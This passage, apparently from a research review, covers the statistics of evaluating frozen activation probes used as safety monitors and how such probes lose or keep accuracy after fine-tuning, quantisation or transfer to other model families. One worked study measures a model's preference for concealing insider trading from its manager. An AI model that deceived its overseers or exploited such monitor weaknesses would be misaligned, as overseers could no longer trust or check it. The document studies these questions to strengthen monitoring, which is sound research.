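The error is worse when the clusters are models. Suppose a probe's true AUROC varies between models with standard deviation τ, and the test on each model adds measurement error with standard deviation s. The standard error of the average over k models is √((τ² + s²)/k). With τ = 0.10, s = 0.01 and five models, the standard error is 0.045. Using ten times as many prompts would reduce s to 0.003 but leave the standard error at 0.045. Adding five more models instead would reduce it to 0.032.

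*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about language models that grade the writing of language learners. One rating per text had a reliability of 0.74, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Five repeated ratings with the same prompt and model raised this only to 0.78. Four ratings would give 0.84 with four prompts on one model, and 0.88 with two prompts on each of two models.

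Related models don't count as independent observations. *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (2026) planned a test on 18 models but ended up with 14, several from the same families. It averaged the results within each family and ran its main test on the seven family averages.

### What five families can show

The sign test is the simplest test for a handful of model families. A worthless probe would be equally likely to rank the two classes correctly or in reverse on each family. Its chance of getting all five families right would be (1/2)⁵, or 1/32, which is about 3% and below the usual 5% threshold. Its chance of getting at least four right would be 6/32, or about 19%.

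Even a probe that succeeds on every family tested may fail on many others. If it fails on a fraction f of all families, the chance of seeing no failures among n tested families is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for f gives the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate.

| Families tested, all passed | One-sided p | Failure rate could still be |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.125 | 63% |
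| 5 | 0.031 | 45% |
| 10 | 0.001 | 26% |
| 20 | 0.000001 | 14% |

Bringing the limit below 5% would require 59 families without a failure, more than anyone is likely to have. These figures also assume that the families are independent and that nobody picked them for being easy.

The number of models limits how small a p-value can be, however large the effect. In *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned one Qwen model four times with different random seeds and measured how far each run had moved from the original. Every run was much further from the original than from the other runs, by nearly 18 standard deviations on average. But they prove that k runs alone cannot give a p-value below 1/(k + 1), here 1/5. If fine-tuning had no effect beyond the variation between runs, the original would be one of five similar models, each equally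 likely to be the one furthest from the rest. The six distances between pairs of runs don't lower this limit, because they all come from the same four runs.

An exact test on too few repetitions cannot reach significance, however large the effect. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) ran an exact test on three repetitions of each experiment. Three repetitions allow only eight combinations of plus and minus signs, so the smallest possible two-sided p is 2/8, and none of the paper's 78 comparisons could have been significant. Calculating the smallest achievable p before registering a test can reveal this problem.

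### Resampling whole clusters, and testing several hypotheses

A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from the data. A clustered bootstrap keeps related observations together by drawing whole clusters with replacement, so a cluster may appear more than once or not at all. The result is recalculated for each draw, and after thousands of draws, the middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) puts a prompt, its paraphrases and all replies to them into one cluster. For one of its measurements, counting every reply separately would have inflated the sample size more than a hundredfold.

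Bootstrapping over model families needs a fair number of families. If a probe beats chance on all five, every bootstrap sample also beats chance, so the interval automatically excludes 0.5. A two-sided sign test on the same data gives p = 1/16, which is not significant at the 5% level. With so few families, printing all five scores is more honest.

Testing several hypotheses calls for a correction, usually Holm's in preregistered work. The researcher sorts the m p-values, compares the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, and stops at the first one that exceeds its threshold. If a plan has four hypotheses with p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.030 and 0.040, the thresholds are 0.0125, 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05. The first two hypotheses pass. The third fails and ends the procedure, so the fourth fails too, even though 0.040 is below 0.05.

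The sign test and the Holm correction together limit how many hypotheses a small study can test. With five families, the lowest possible p-value is 1/32, or 0.031. With two hypotheses, Holm requires at least one p-value to be 0.025 or lower, so a team with five families can test only one hypothesis this way. Six families allow up to three.

No correction for multiple testing is needed if success requires every test to pass. *Before the Choice* (2026) used this stricter rule to test whether a probe could read a model's upcoming choice from its activations. The probe had to beat four baselines, with the lower end of all four confidence intervals above zero. The bootstrap resampled the 200 families of related test scenarios that contributed data. The probe got both scenarios right in 2.0% of pairs, compared with 2.8% expected from guessing. It did 17 percentage points worse than a baseline that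 used the text and an observed choice, so the verdict was "not met".

### Claims that nothing was lost

Researchers often want to report that a frozen probe works as well on the new model as on the old one. A non-significant difference does not establish this, because a small study can miss a real difference. Chen and colleagues could not distinguish the effect of one kind of training from the variation between repeated runs, and they described this as a non-detection rather than an absence of change.

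To support a claim of no loss, the researcher fixes a margin in advance, the largest loss that would not matter in practice, and checks whether the whole confidence interval lies inside it. Take a margin of 0.05 in AUROC:

| Change in AUROC | 95% interval | Significant? | Within the margin? |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.01 | −0.03 to +0.01 | No | Yes |
| −0.01 | −0.08 to +0.06 | No | Not shown |
| −0.02 | −0.03 to −0.01 | Yes | Yes |

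If an improvement would be welcome, only the lower end of the interval matters. A monitor also needs a second margin, for its false-alarm rate, because Shire and Kim's worst case would have passed any reasonable test on AUROC.

Five models are often too few to show that the average change in AUROC is within 0.05 of zero. If the change varies between models with a standard deviation of 0.05, the 95% confidence interval around the average extends 0.062 either side, so it would not fit inside that margin even if the average were exactly zero. With ten models, the interval would extend 0.036 either side and would fit if the average were zero.

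### A worked analysis plan

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) combines most of these tools in one plan. The study measured how strongly a model preferred a deceptive answer to a truthful one by calculating the deceptive answer's share of their combined probability, P(D) / (P(D) + P(T)). It didn't use activation probes. In one experiment, the model played an automated stock trader that had acted on inside information and then had to answer its manager's questions.

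Shkolnikov asked the question in different wordings for each scenario, some where "yes" was the honest answer and some where "no" was, so each scenario produced several measurements. The plan therefore resamples whole scenarios in a clustered bootstrap, keeping both versions together when the same scenario appears under two conditions. Holm's correction applies within each preregistered family of hypotheses. A result counts as showing no difference only if its 95% interval lies entirely within ±0.05.

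The plan also includes questions that check whether the model understands the scenario. If the model fails them, Shkolnikov still reports the comparison but does not interpret it. The model failed them when the experiment varied whether concealment would protect the trader's profits. An earlier version of the analysis omitted that result, and the list of deviations records the change.

Shkolnikov tested two models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, and did not pool their results. When the manager didn't already know about the tip, the preference for concealment was 33 percentage points stronger in Gemma and 13 points stronger in Qwen. These are averages across question wordings, and the effects were much larger with positively framed questions (59 and 25 points) than with negatively framed ones (8 and 1 points).

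The bootstrap intervals show how much the result might vary across similar scenarios on these two models, but they provide little evidence about a third. Two families would both show an effect in the predicted direction by chance one time in four, and a single interval pooled over all scenarios would have hidden that weakness. A frozen-probe study can use the same plan with the target model as an extra level, resampling scenarios to get an interval for each model and then counting the families that show the effect.

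### Turning an interval into a verdict

Registering a threshold for a meaningful effect before a study prevents arguments about the result afterwards. Richards (2026) used one in *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?*, a study of the geometry of Gemma 2 2B. Holonomy measures how far a pair of axes turns when carried around a small loop in activation space. Richards used a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that breaks each activation into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Richards predicted that loops in a plane defined by two active features would show more holonomy than those in a plane defined by one active and one inactive feature.

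Richards decided that a difference of less than 25% would not matter. On the logarithmic scale of the analysis, that puts the threshold at log 1.25, or 0.223. The rule has four outcomes:

| Verdict | Condition |
|---|---|
| Corroborated | The whole 95% interval is above the threshold |
| Falsified | The whole interval is below the threshold |
| Inconclusive | The interval includes the threshold |
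| Undefined | The data do not allow the comparison |

The study measured both kinds of plane at 390 points, a number chosen to give a 90% chance of detecting an effect as large as the threshold. The result was −0.294, with an interval from −0.440 to −0.149. This falsified the prediction. The effect was in the opposite direction, and planes with two active features had about 26% less holonomy.

"Falsified" covers several different results under this rule. A second prediction, that holonomy grows with the size of the activation's component in the plane, received the same verdict with an interval from −0.227 to +0.039, which is compatible with no effect. The rule also has no threshold for an effect in the unexpected direction, a gap that a plan can avoid by setting thresholds on both sides. Richards calls the reversal material, but its interval includes −0.223, so the same rule with its signs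 reversed would give "inconclusive" on whether the reversal was large enough to matter.

A frozen-probe study could preregister a threshold of 0.5 for the share of above-chance AUROC that the probe keeps on new models. Suppose the shares for five model families are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4. The average is 0.68, but the 95% interval over families runs from 0.44 to 0.92. Because that interval includes the threshold, the result is "inconclusive", even though four of the five families passed and each score may rest on thousands of prompts. Ten families with the same average and spread would give an interval from 0.54 to 0.82, which is entirely above the threshold, so the result would be "corroborated".

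## Frozen probes on successors of the same model

A frozen probe transfers most easily to a successor, a model that developers made by changing the source model's weights. A successor normally keeps the source's width, depth and tokeniser (the software that splits text into tokens), so the probe fits without alignment.

Developers make successors in several ways. Instruction tuning turns a base model into a chat assistant, and distillation trains a model on text from a stronger one. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. Quantisation saves memory by storing each weight less precisely, for example in 4 bits instead of 16.

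Two studies seem to disagree about how well frozen probes work on successors of the same model. Tsatsos (2026) found that frozen probes for harmful requests ranked prompts about as well on successors as on the base models. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, found that frozen probes often got much worse after fine-tuning.

### What a rotation costs

Suppose each activation had only two numbers. Harmless prompts form a round cloud centred on (0, 0) and harmful prompts form one centred on (3, 0), each with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. For a probe that uses only the first number, the class means are d = 3 standard deviations apart, which gives an AUROC of 0.983.

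In the successor, the harmful cloud is centred on (2.6, 1.5). The clouds are still 3 apart, but the line between them has turned by 30°. The frozen probe still reads only the first number, so it sees a separation of 2.6 and its AUROC falls to 0.967. For a rotation of θ,

separation seen by the frozen probe = d × cos θ

| Rotation | Separation kept | AUROC, if 0.983 before | AUROC, if 0.90 before |
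|---|---|---|---|
| 17° | 96% | 0.979 | 0.89 |
| 30° | 87% | 0.967 | 0.87 |
| 35° | 82% | 0.959 | 0.85 |
| 60° | 50% | 0.856 | 0.74 |
| 90° | 0% | 0.500 | 0.50 |

A rotation of 35° is small for a model with thousands of dimensions, where two random directions are nearly always close to perpendicular. But with d = 3, even a 30° rotation would reduce the share of harmful prompts caught from 75% to 61%, at a threshold that flags 1% of harmless prompts.

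The formula assumes that both classes form round Gaussian clouds of equal spread, that the probe originally pointed from one centre to the other, and that the successor changed only the direction of the line between the centres. Real successors can break the last assumption in ways that help the frozen probe. If the harmful cloud had moved to (3, 1.73), the line between the centres would also have turned by 30°, but the separation along the frozen probe would still be 3, so the probe would perform as well as before. The centres would now be 3.46 apart, so a refitted probe would do better, and the frozen probe would capture 87% of the full separation.

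Real clouds are also elongated. If both clouds in the last example were three times as wide along the second axis, the extra separation there would hardly help a refitted probe, and the frozen probe would separate the clouds 98% as well. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, call directions like this axis invisible to the frozen probe, because activations can move any distance along them without changing its score.

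Measured angles also include sampling noise, because researchers estimate each direction from a limited number of prompts. Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, gives the cosine to expect between two estimates made on separate halves of the same prompts, with the same model:

expected cosine ≈ 1 / (1 + 4/κ), where κ = nρ² / width

Here n is the number of prompts per class and ρ is the distance between the class averages, in units of the typical standard deviation of one coordinate. At one layer of a small Qwen model, with 256 prompts per class, κ was 188 and the expected cosine was 0.979. This cosine looks like a 12° rotation, even though the underlying direction has not changed.

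### Four base models and eight successors

Tsatsos used Qwen2.5-Math 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, and the 14B and 32B versions of Qwen2.5. Each had two successors: a reasoning model that DeepSeek distilled from R1's outputs, and the original developer's chat model. Tsatsos left out models trained only by reinforcement learning because the available ones had changed too little from their base models to test whether a probe still works after a model changes.

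The training prompts came from XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe requests that share alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process and how to kill a person. Tsatsos sorted the prompts into eight groups by type, then trained the probe on seven groups and tested it on the eighth, repeating this until each group had served as the test group. Each test therefore used a type of request that was absent from training, and Tsatsos chose the layer using only the training groups.

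| Base model | Successor | Rotation | Probe on base | Frozen probe on successor | Refitted probe on successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | Distilled | 35° | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 |
| | Chat | 34° | | 0.872 | 0.899 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Distilled | 35° | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 |
| | Chat | 24° | | 0.925 | 0.948 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Distilled | 31° | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 |
| | Chat | 17° | | 0.926 | 0.951 |
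| Qwen2.5 32B | Distilled | 31° | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 |
| | Chat | 17° | | 0.938 | 0.948 |

The rotations ranged from 17° to 35°, and correcting for sampling noise changed the cosines for the distilled models by at most 0.03. Changes in the frozen probe's AUROC ranged from −0.011 to +0.027 and showed no clear relation to the angle.

One reason is that the successors were easier to probe. A refitted probe did better on every successor than the original probe did on the base model. On the Qwen2.5 14B chat model, the frozen probe scored 0.027 higher than it had on the base model but 0.025 lower than the refitted probe. Wu and Wei also refitted truth probes on OLMo-3, a family with published checkpoints from each stage of training. Those probes had lower error after post-training, however many labels they were fitted on.

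On the distilled models, the frozen probes also kept 88% to 98% of the refitted probe's separation, more than the 82% to 86% that the rotation formula predicts. This is consistent with some of the movement being in directions that don't affect the probe's output, but Tsatsos calls this interpretation exploratory because it rests on four averages, and the chat models showed no consistent pattern.

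Distillation also rotated directions unrelated to harm. Tsatsos built 38 control directions from other labels, such as whether a prompt starts with "How", and they rotated by similar amounts. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) measured rotation for another property, whether a model represents that it is being tested. The direction in the base version of Olmo 7B was about 44° from the one in its post-trained versions, while the directions in successive post-trained versions were within 4° of each other. A probe fitted after the first stage of post-training may therefore be subject to much less rotation than one fitted on the base model.

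These results do not rule out a loss of accuracy. Any two of the eight training sets share six of their seven groups, so the eight test results are not independent, and Tsatsos warns that the confidence intervals are too narrow by an unknown amount. For the distilled models, the lower ends of those intervals ranged from −0.045 to −0.006. Tsatsos therefore claims "similar observed accuracy, not demonstrated equivalence".

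A second test avoided the overlap by training each probe once on all of XSTest and testing it on OR-Bench, a separate set with 1,319 benign requests that sound harmful and 655 toxic ones. The change in AUROC between base model and successor ranged from −0.015 to +0.053.

### How much of the surviving signal was in the words

Tsatsos also ran text-only classifiers on the same prompts. On XSTest, the best of them had an AUROC of 0.728, and the probes on the base models beat it by 0.15 to 0.20. On OR-Bench, the text-only classifier scored 0.640, and the probes beat it by 0.03 to 0.20. The smallest advantage was on Llama, whose probe scored 0.669, so that probe's success on the Llama successors is little evidence that the successors preserved anything beyond what can be predicted from the prompts' wording.

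At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless but alarming-sounding OR-Bench requests on the base models, compared with at most 3% of ordinary instructions. On the distilled successors, the same probes at the same threshold flagged 38% to 68% of those OR-Bench requests.

### Two chat models and twelve updates

Duan started from models that were already chat assistants, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B. The study used four kinds of probe, which Duan calls monitors:

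- harmful requests;
- high-stakes situations, using artificial prompts made from templates;
- personal information, such as private details in a text;
- refusal, using XSTest's safe and unsafe requests.

Duan read each property at six layers with five probes trained on different samples, then applied up to twelve updates to each model. Three of the quantised versions existed only for Qwen, leaving 2,520 combinations (cells). Before the full run, Duan fixed three criteria. A cell was eligible if the probe's AUROC on the original model was at least 0.75. A fall of 0.05 or more counted as a large drop, and an AUROC below 0.70 after the update counted as a failure. All the cells were eligible.

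| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | Large drops | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006, depending on the method | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged into the model's weights | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| LoRA on a quantised model (QLoRA) | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Quantisation may have done so little damage because it aims to preserve what the original network computes. However, in a simulation on Qwen2.5 1.5B, Varshney detected a small rotation of the refusal direction at 4 bits, beyond what sampling noise would produce, and none at 8 bits.

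The frequency of large drops also depended on the type of probe. Across all updates, 57% of cells for personal information had large drops, compared with 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high stakes and 8% for refusal. Only 16 of the 768 large drops followed quantisation, so the rates after fine-tuning were higher. After fine-tuning, at least 82% of cells for personal information had large drops, compared with at most 12% for refusal. Duan suggests that a narrow, superficial property may depend on directions that fine-tuning moves easily. Some of the fine-tuning also taught the models to remove personal information from texts, which may have changed what the probe was reading.

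The 1,680 fine-tuning cells amount to far fewer independent observations, because they come from only eight separately trained versions, four for each original model. Merging a LoRA update into the weights should give the same network apart from small numerical differences, and the merged cells failed in almost exactly the same places as the unmerged ones. The study therefore gives strong evidence that these eight updates damaged many probes, but not a precise estimate of how often fine-tuning in general would do so.

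Duan also tried to forecast the damage from information available before testing the updated model, such as the layer and the original probe's score. For a type of update left out of the forecasting model's training data, the predictions had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the actual changes, compared with 0.58 for the best table of past averages. For a model left out of that data, the advantage was only 0.03, below the 0.05 that Duan had required in advance. Such a forecast could help a team decide which probes to test first.

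### Drift or erasure

A frozen probe could fail because the successor no longer carries the information, or because it carries it along a different direction, which is usually called drift. Refitting the probe can distinguish the two. If a probe scored 0.85 on the original model and 0.72 after an update, and a refitted probe scored 0.84, refitting would have recovered 0.12 of the lost 0.13, or 92%. In 42 cells where Duan tried this, the median recovery was 98%, which suggests drift.

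Work on sparse autoencoders supports this. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues found that a base model's features remained relevant in its chat version but activated in different patterns.

Successors sometimes lose information as well. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, trained probes to tell whether a person or an AI had written a German text, using six base models and their post-trained versions. At the last token of the prompt, refitted probes did worse after post-training in four of the six families on at least one set of texts. In Gemma 3 4B, the separation between human and AI texts shrank by 0.9 standard deviations on one set.

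Refitting also recovers some properties more easily than others. Whether a prompt contains a phone number is visible in the prompt, so any model that still reads the text properly has access to the answer. Refitting is less certain to recover a property that depends on the model's own plans or beliefs, and none of Duan's four monitors was for such a property.

### Realignment without labels

If the signal has only drifted, it may be possible to map the successor's activations back to the old coordinates. The researcher runs the same unlabelled prompts through both models. Each prompt gives a pair of activations, u from the original model and v from the successor. The researcher then looks for a matrix A that makes Av as close as possible to u, for instance by minimising the sum of squared differences

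Σ ‖A vᵢ − uᵢ‖²

The old probe scores the translated activation, w · (Av) + b. In the two-number example, A would rotate every activation back by 30°, moving the harmful centre from (2.6, 1.5) to (3, 0) and restoring the full separation.

Lee and Kondor give a theoretical reason to try a linear map. They prove that, under fairly standard conditions, if two models give identical output scores for every input, their final-layer activations are related by an invertible linear map and possibly a constant shift. Any linear probe on one model's final layer then has an exact counterpart on the other's. But successors do not produce identical outputs, and most probes read earlier layers, so experiments are needed to show how well realignment works in practice.

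Duan tested realignment in 216 cells. Of these, 111 needed repair, and realignment repaired all of them. A cell counted as repaired if realignment recovered at least half the lost AUROC or brought it back above 0.70. This standard is lenient, since a probe that fell from 0.95 to 0.65 would count as repaired at 0.71, but most of the reported recoveries were much better. For personal information, the best realigned scores were 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 on the original model. Shuffling the pairs so that u and v came from different prompts, or using a random rotation, gave much worse results than no repair, so the map depended on the real correspondence between the two models.

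A realigned probe is a frozen probe with alignment, not a strictly frozen one, because realignment gives it new weights on the successor. Since w · (Av) equals (Aᵀw) · v, the new weights are Aᵀw, and they are fitted without labels. For a model 3,584 numbers wide, A has almost 13 million entries, so the method of fitting it matters. Duan does not name the method, so Shire and Kim had to choose their own when they followed up the result. They tried ridge regression, which allows any linear map but penalises large entries, and orthogonal Procrustes, which allows only rotations and reflections.

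Ridge and Procrustes realignment both preserved the AUROC in Shire and Kim's tests, though the frozen probes had lost little without realignment. With the old threshold, the false-alarm rate was off by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 comparisons after ridge realignment and in 13 of 27 after Procrustes. Shire and Kim also tried rescoring 1,000 stored harmless prompts on the new model and resetting the threshold. In the nine cases where they report this repair, the average false-alarm rate was within 2% of its target. A team that updates its model may therefore need realignment to restore the ranking and a new threshold to restore the false-alarm rate.

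### Why the two studies disagree

| | Tsatsos | Duan |
|---|---|---|
| Source models | Four base models | Two chat models |
| Changes to the model | Distillation and instruction tuning | Quantisation and LoRA |
| What the probes detect | Harmful requests | Four properties |
| Token position | Average of the last eight tokens, plain text | Last token, chat format |
| Layers | Best layer on the training prompts | Six fixed layers |
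| Main result | Average change in AUROC | Share of cells that fell by 0.05 or more |

The criterion for a large drop doesn't explain the difference. None of the 16 changes that Tsatsos reports across the two test sets was a drop as large as 0.05. When Duan varied the cut-off between 0.03 and 0.07, every kind of fine-tuning still produced large drops in more than 35% of cells.

The choice of layer can't explain Tsatsos's stable results either. A simpler probe based on class averages lost at most 0.030 at any layer of any successor. Layers may still explain part of Duan's losses, which were concentrated in particular combinations of property and layer.

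A probe's stability clearly depends on what it detects. Duan's refusal probe, which used the same XSTest prompts as Tsatsos, was the most stable of the four, with a median change of −0.005. Its high starting score helped. Under the rotation formula, turning the direction by 35° would lower AUROC by only 0.015 for a probe that starts at 0.993, as the refusal probe typically did, and by 0.048 for one that starts at 0.848, the typical score for personal information. But the probes for personal information lost 0.13 to 0.15 in the repair tests, which would take a rotation of nearly 60°, so their lower starting score cannot fully explain the loss.

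Using XSTest doesn't guarantee that a frozen probe will stay stable, however. Bakker and Louizos also used it, and their ordinary frozen probes lost about 0.08 to 0.10 AUROC after small refusal fine-tunes of Qwen2.5 3B.

Token position is a plausible cause. At the last token of a chat prompt, the model is about to answer, and post-training mostly changes how models answer. When Laubrock moved probes between base and post-trained models, the probes lost at most 0.15 standard deviations of separation on average at the tokens of the text. At the last token of the prompt, the loss grew with depth and reached 0.7 to 1.9 standard deviations in the upper third of the network.

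Shire and Kim found a similar contrast for one update of OLMo-2. AUROC rose by 0.003 when they averaged over the user's message but fell by 0.048 when they read the last token of the chat format. They also reselected the layer and probe settings for the second test, so position may not explain the whole difference. Neither result shows that position caused the losses Duan measured, and Duan's check suggests that the last prompt token isn't the worst place to read. In 12 cells, probes that read the model's response lost 0.082, compared with 0.030 for those that read the prompt.

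The effect of the kind of training is harder to assess. Duan's probes lost more after a small LoRA update than probes did after distillation on hundreds of thousands of long answers, though one might expect distillation to do more damage. When Shire and Kim ran their own LoRA updates on a Mistral model, the median loss was 0.009, about a quarter of Duan's. They used a different model, dataset and prompts from Duan, and they call the difference in loss unexplained.

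Running all four of Duan's monitors on Tsatsos's eight successors, at both token positions, would show how much the results depend on the property and how much on the position. Applying Duan's LoRA updates to the base models as well would test whether probes on chat models are more fragile than probes on base models.

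## Frozen probes on unrelated model families

Unlike a successor, a model from an unrelated family does not inherit the source model's coordinates, so researchers have to translate the target's activations into coordinates that both models share before they can apply the probe.

### Equal widths, different axes

Retraining a model from a new random seed is enough to change the axes along which its activations encode information. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) compared nine copies of Pythia 70M trained from different seeds. He trained a sparse autoencoder on one copy's activations and used it to reconstruct the activations of the others. From the third layer onwards, the average scores were below zero, on a scale where 1 is perfect reconstruction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation.

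McCann then fitted a rotation R for each pair of copies, the one that brought their activations on the same texts as close together as possible. After the rotation, the same autoencoder scored between 0.85 and 0.99. The size of a rotation can be measured by its distance from no rotation at all:

‖R − I‖ = √(2d − 2 tr R)

Here d is the width of the residual stream and tr R is the sum of the diagonal entries of R. For a random rotation tr R is close to zero, so at Pythia's width of 512 the distance should be √1024, or 32.00, and the average in McCann's data was 31.99. Dividing tr R by d gives the average cosine between a direction and its rotated counterpart, which is 0.0006 here. A typical direction in one copy is therefore almost perpendicular to its counterpart in another, whereas Tsatsos measured angles of only 17° to 35° between base models and their successors.

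McCann concludes that the rotations are uniformly random, but the tests can't establish that. Shifting all 512 coordinates along by one place would give the same distance and spread the rotation angles just as evenly. McCann ruled out a simple reordering like this one, but other structured rotations could also pass the tests. Another result is hard to reconcile with random rotation. When autoencoders were trained separately on different copies, the best matches between their feature directions had an average cosine of 0.91 to 0.93, whereas random rotation should leave the best matches below 0.2. The high cosines could arise if the autoencoders all started from the same random values and changed little during training.

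A good reconstruction also doesn't guarantee that a probe will transfer, because reconstruction quality depends mainly on the directions in which activations vary most. Even after rotation, a feature's activity in one copy correlated with its activity in another at only 0.25 to 0.44 on average, depending on the layer.

Bakker and Louizos tested raw probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, two unrelated models with the same width and number of layers. Across 24 tests on trivia questions, the transferred probes had an average AUROC of 0.480, compared with 0.966 for probes tested on the models they were trained on. Individual scores ranged from 0.196 to 0.695, so anyone who ran only one or two tests might have reported partial success or a striking reversal. When the researchers represented activations by their angles to shared anchors, the average rose to 0.940.

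### Ways to translate between models

The simplest translation is a fitted rotation like McCann's, which needs two models of equal width. An affine map, Av + c, can also stretch the activations, shift them and change their width. In 2025, Alan Chen, Jack Merullo and others, whose work McCann mentions, learned affine maps between language models of different sizes. They used the maps to transfer autoencoder weights, so that an autoencoder for the larger model could start training from the smaller model's features.

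Both methods fit a new set of numbers for every pair of models. Using anchors avoids this fitting. Luca Moschella and colleagues introduced the idea in 2023 as "relative representations". With 300 anchors, each activation becomes a list of 300 distances or angles to the anchors, whatever the model's width.

| Method | What researchers take from the target | Differences between models that it removes |
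|---|---|---|
| Fitted rotation | Activations on shared texts, to fit R | Rotation and reflection |
| Affine map | Activations on shared texts, to fit A and c | Rotation, stretching, shifts and width |
| Angles to anchors | Activations on the anchors, with nothing to fit | Rotation, reflection, uniform scaling and width |

A two-dimensional case shows why angles help. Suppose the source model gives an example the activation (4, 3) and two anchors the activations (1, 0) and (0, 1). The example is 37° from the first anchor and 53° from the second. The other rows of the table show what happens if a second model encodes the same information in different coordinates.

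| Second model | Example | First anchor | Second anchor | Angles to the anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the source | (4, 3) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 37° and 53° |
| Rotated by 90° and doubled in size | (−6, 8) | (0, 2) | (−2, 0) | 37° and 53° |
| First number doubled | (8, 3) | (2, 0) | (0, 1) | 21° and 69° |
| 3 added to the first number | (7, 3) | (4, 0) | (3, 1) | 23° and 5° |

A probe that uses the angles gives the same score after a rotation or a uniform change of scale. Stretching one axis changes the angles, and a shift can change which anchor is nearest. Subtracting the average anchor activation before measuring angles removes the effect of a shift, but not of stretching.

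A linear map can undo some changes that alter angles. The linear map in Lee and Kondor's theorem, for example, may stretch the activations, which can change the angles between them. If anchored probes work across families despite relying on these angles, the models must agree more closely than the theorem guarantees.

### Six models and four models

Bakker and Louizos avoid having to match layers by using all of them. They join the activations from every layer into one long vector, which has 131,072 numbers for Llama 3.1 8B, and measure its angle to the same kind of vector for each anchor. If u and v are the vectors for an example and an anchor, and u_ℓ and v_ℓ are their parts from layer ℓ, then

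cos(angle) = Σ u_ℓ · v_ℓ / √(Σ‖u_ℓ‖² × Σ‖v_ℓ‖²)

The angle stays the same even if every layer has its own rotation. But layers with longer activation vectors count for more, so two models may differ if their activations grow at different rates through the network. Probes on a single layer chosen using source data did about as well. The main advantage of the whole-network version is that it doesn't require choosing a layer.

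The team tested three kinds of task:

- **Trivia.** The model answers multiple-choice questions. Just before it answers, one probe predicts which option it will choose and another predicts which option is correct.
- **Safety.** The model responds to prompts from two datasets, BeaverTails and Toxic-chat. The probe predicts whether Llama Guard, a separate safety classifier, will label the response unsafe.
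- **Mathematics.** After the model has written 128 tokens of a solution, the probe predicts whether the final answer will be correct.

The trivia and safety tasks used six models: two Llamas, two Qwen2.5 models, a Qwen3 and a Mistral. Several of these solved too few mathematics problems to train a probe on, so the mathematics task used Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 4B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 3 12B. Within each set, each model was the target in turn, and the others supplied the probes.

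For each target, they selected the probe that did best on the other source models, a step they call source-only calibration. The selected probe keeps the means and standard deviations from its source. The refitted probe in the table is an anchored probe trained on the target itself. The last column compares the selected frozen probe's above-chance AUROC with the refitted probe's.

| What the probe predicts | Refitted probe | Frozen, average source | Frozen, selected source | Share kept |
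|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's choice of answer | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 99% |
| The correct answer | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 91% |
| An unsafe response | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 85% |
| A correct mathematics solution | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 88% |

For mathematics, the selected frozen probe matched the AUROC of 0.78 achieved by an ordinary probe trained on the target model's raw activations. But there were large losses on some datasets that can't be seen in the averages. On two-option questions from TruthfulQA, a dataset built around common misconceptions, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.73. For safety, the share of unsafe responses caught at a 10% false-alarm rate fell from 82% to 64% on BeaverTails and from 66% to 53% on Toxic-chat.

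Transfer depended more on which model a probe came from than on whether the two models belonged to the same family. On the safety tasks, probes had an average AUROC of 0.85 when transferred within a family and 0.81 between families. Probes from Mistral averaged only 0.66 on other models, while those from the other five models averaged between 0.82 and 0.88. Other models' probes still worked well on Mistral. Mistral's BeaverTails probe scored 0.43 on Llama 3.1 8B, so even an anchored probe can do worse than guessing.

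Non-linear probes were more sensitive than linear probes to how activations were normalized. Small neural-network probes scored 0.58 and 0.63 on the two safety datasets when they kept the source model's means and standard deviations. Recomputing these statistics from the target model's activations on the anchors, which required no labels, raised the scores to 0.77 and 0.78. The same change altered the linear probes' scores by only about 0.01.

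Bakker and Louizos also changed the dataset and the model together. Selected probes for mathematics scored 0.71 on GSM8K, a set of easier word problems, while ordinary probes that stayed on their own model scored 0.63. Safety probes did less well. They scored 0.65 from BeaverTails to Toxic-chat and 0.80 in the other direction.

### Families from outside the pool

Targets in the six-model pool often had a close relative among the sources, as with the two Llamas. The harder test used models from outside the pool. Bakker and Louizos fixed the probes and the choice of source before introducing these models or their labels. Each cell gives the frozen probe's AUROC, then the refitted probe's.

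| What the probe predicts | OLMo 3 7B | Gemma 3 12B | GPT-OSS 20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct trivia answer | 0.90, 0.93 | 0.94, 0.96 | 0.94, 0.96 |
| Unsafe response, Toxic-chat | 0.88, 0.90 | 0.73, 0.87 | 0.67, 0.73 |
| Unsafe response, BeaverTails | 0.79, 0.95 | 0.63, 0.86 | 0.58, 0.85 |
| Correct mathematics solution | In the pool | In the pool | 0.52, 0.79 |

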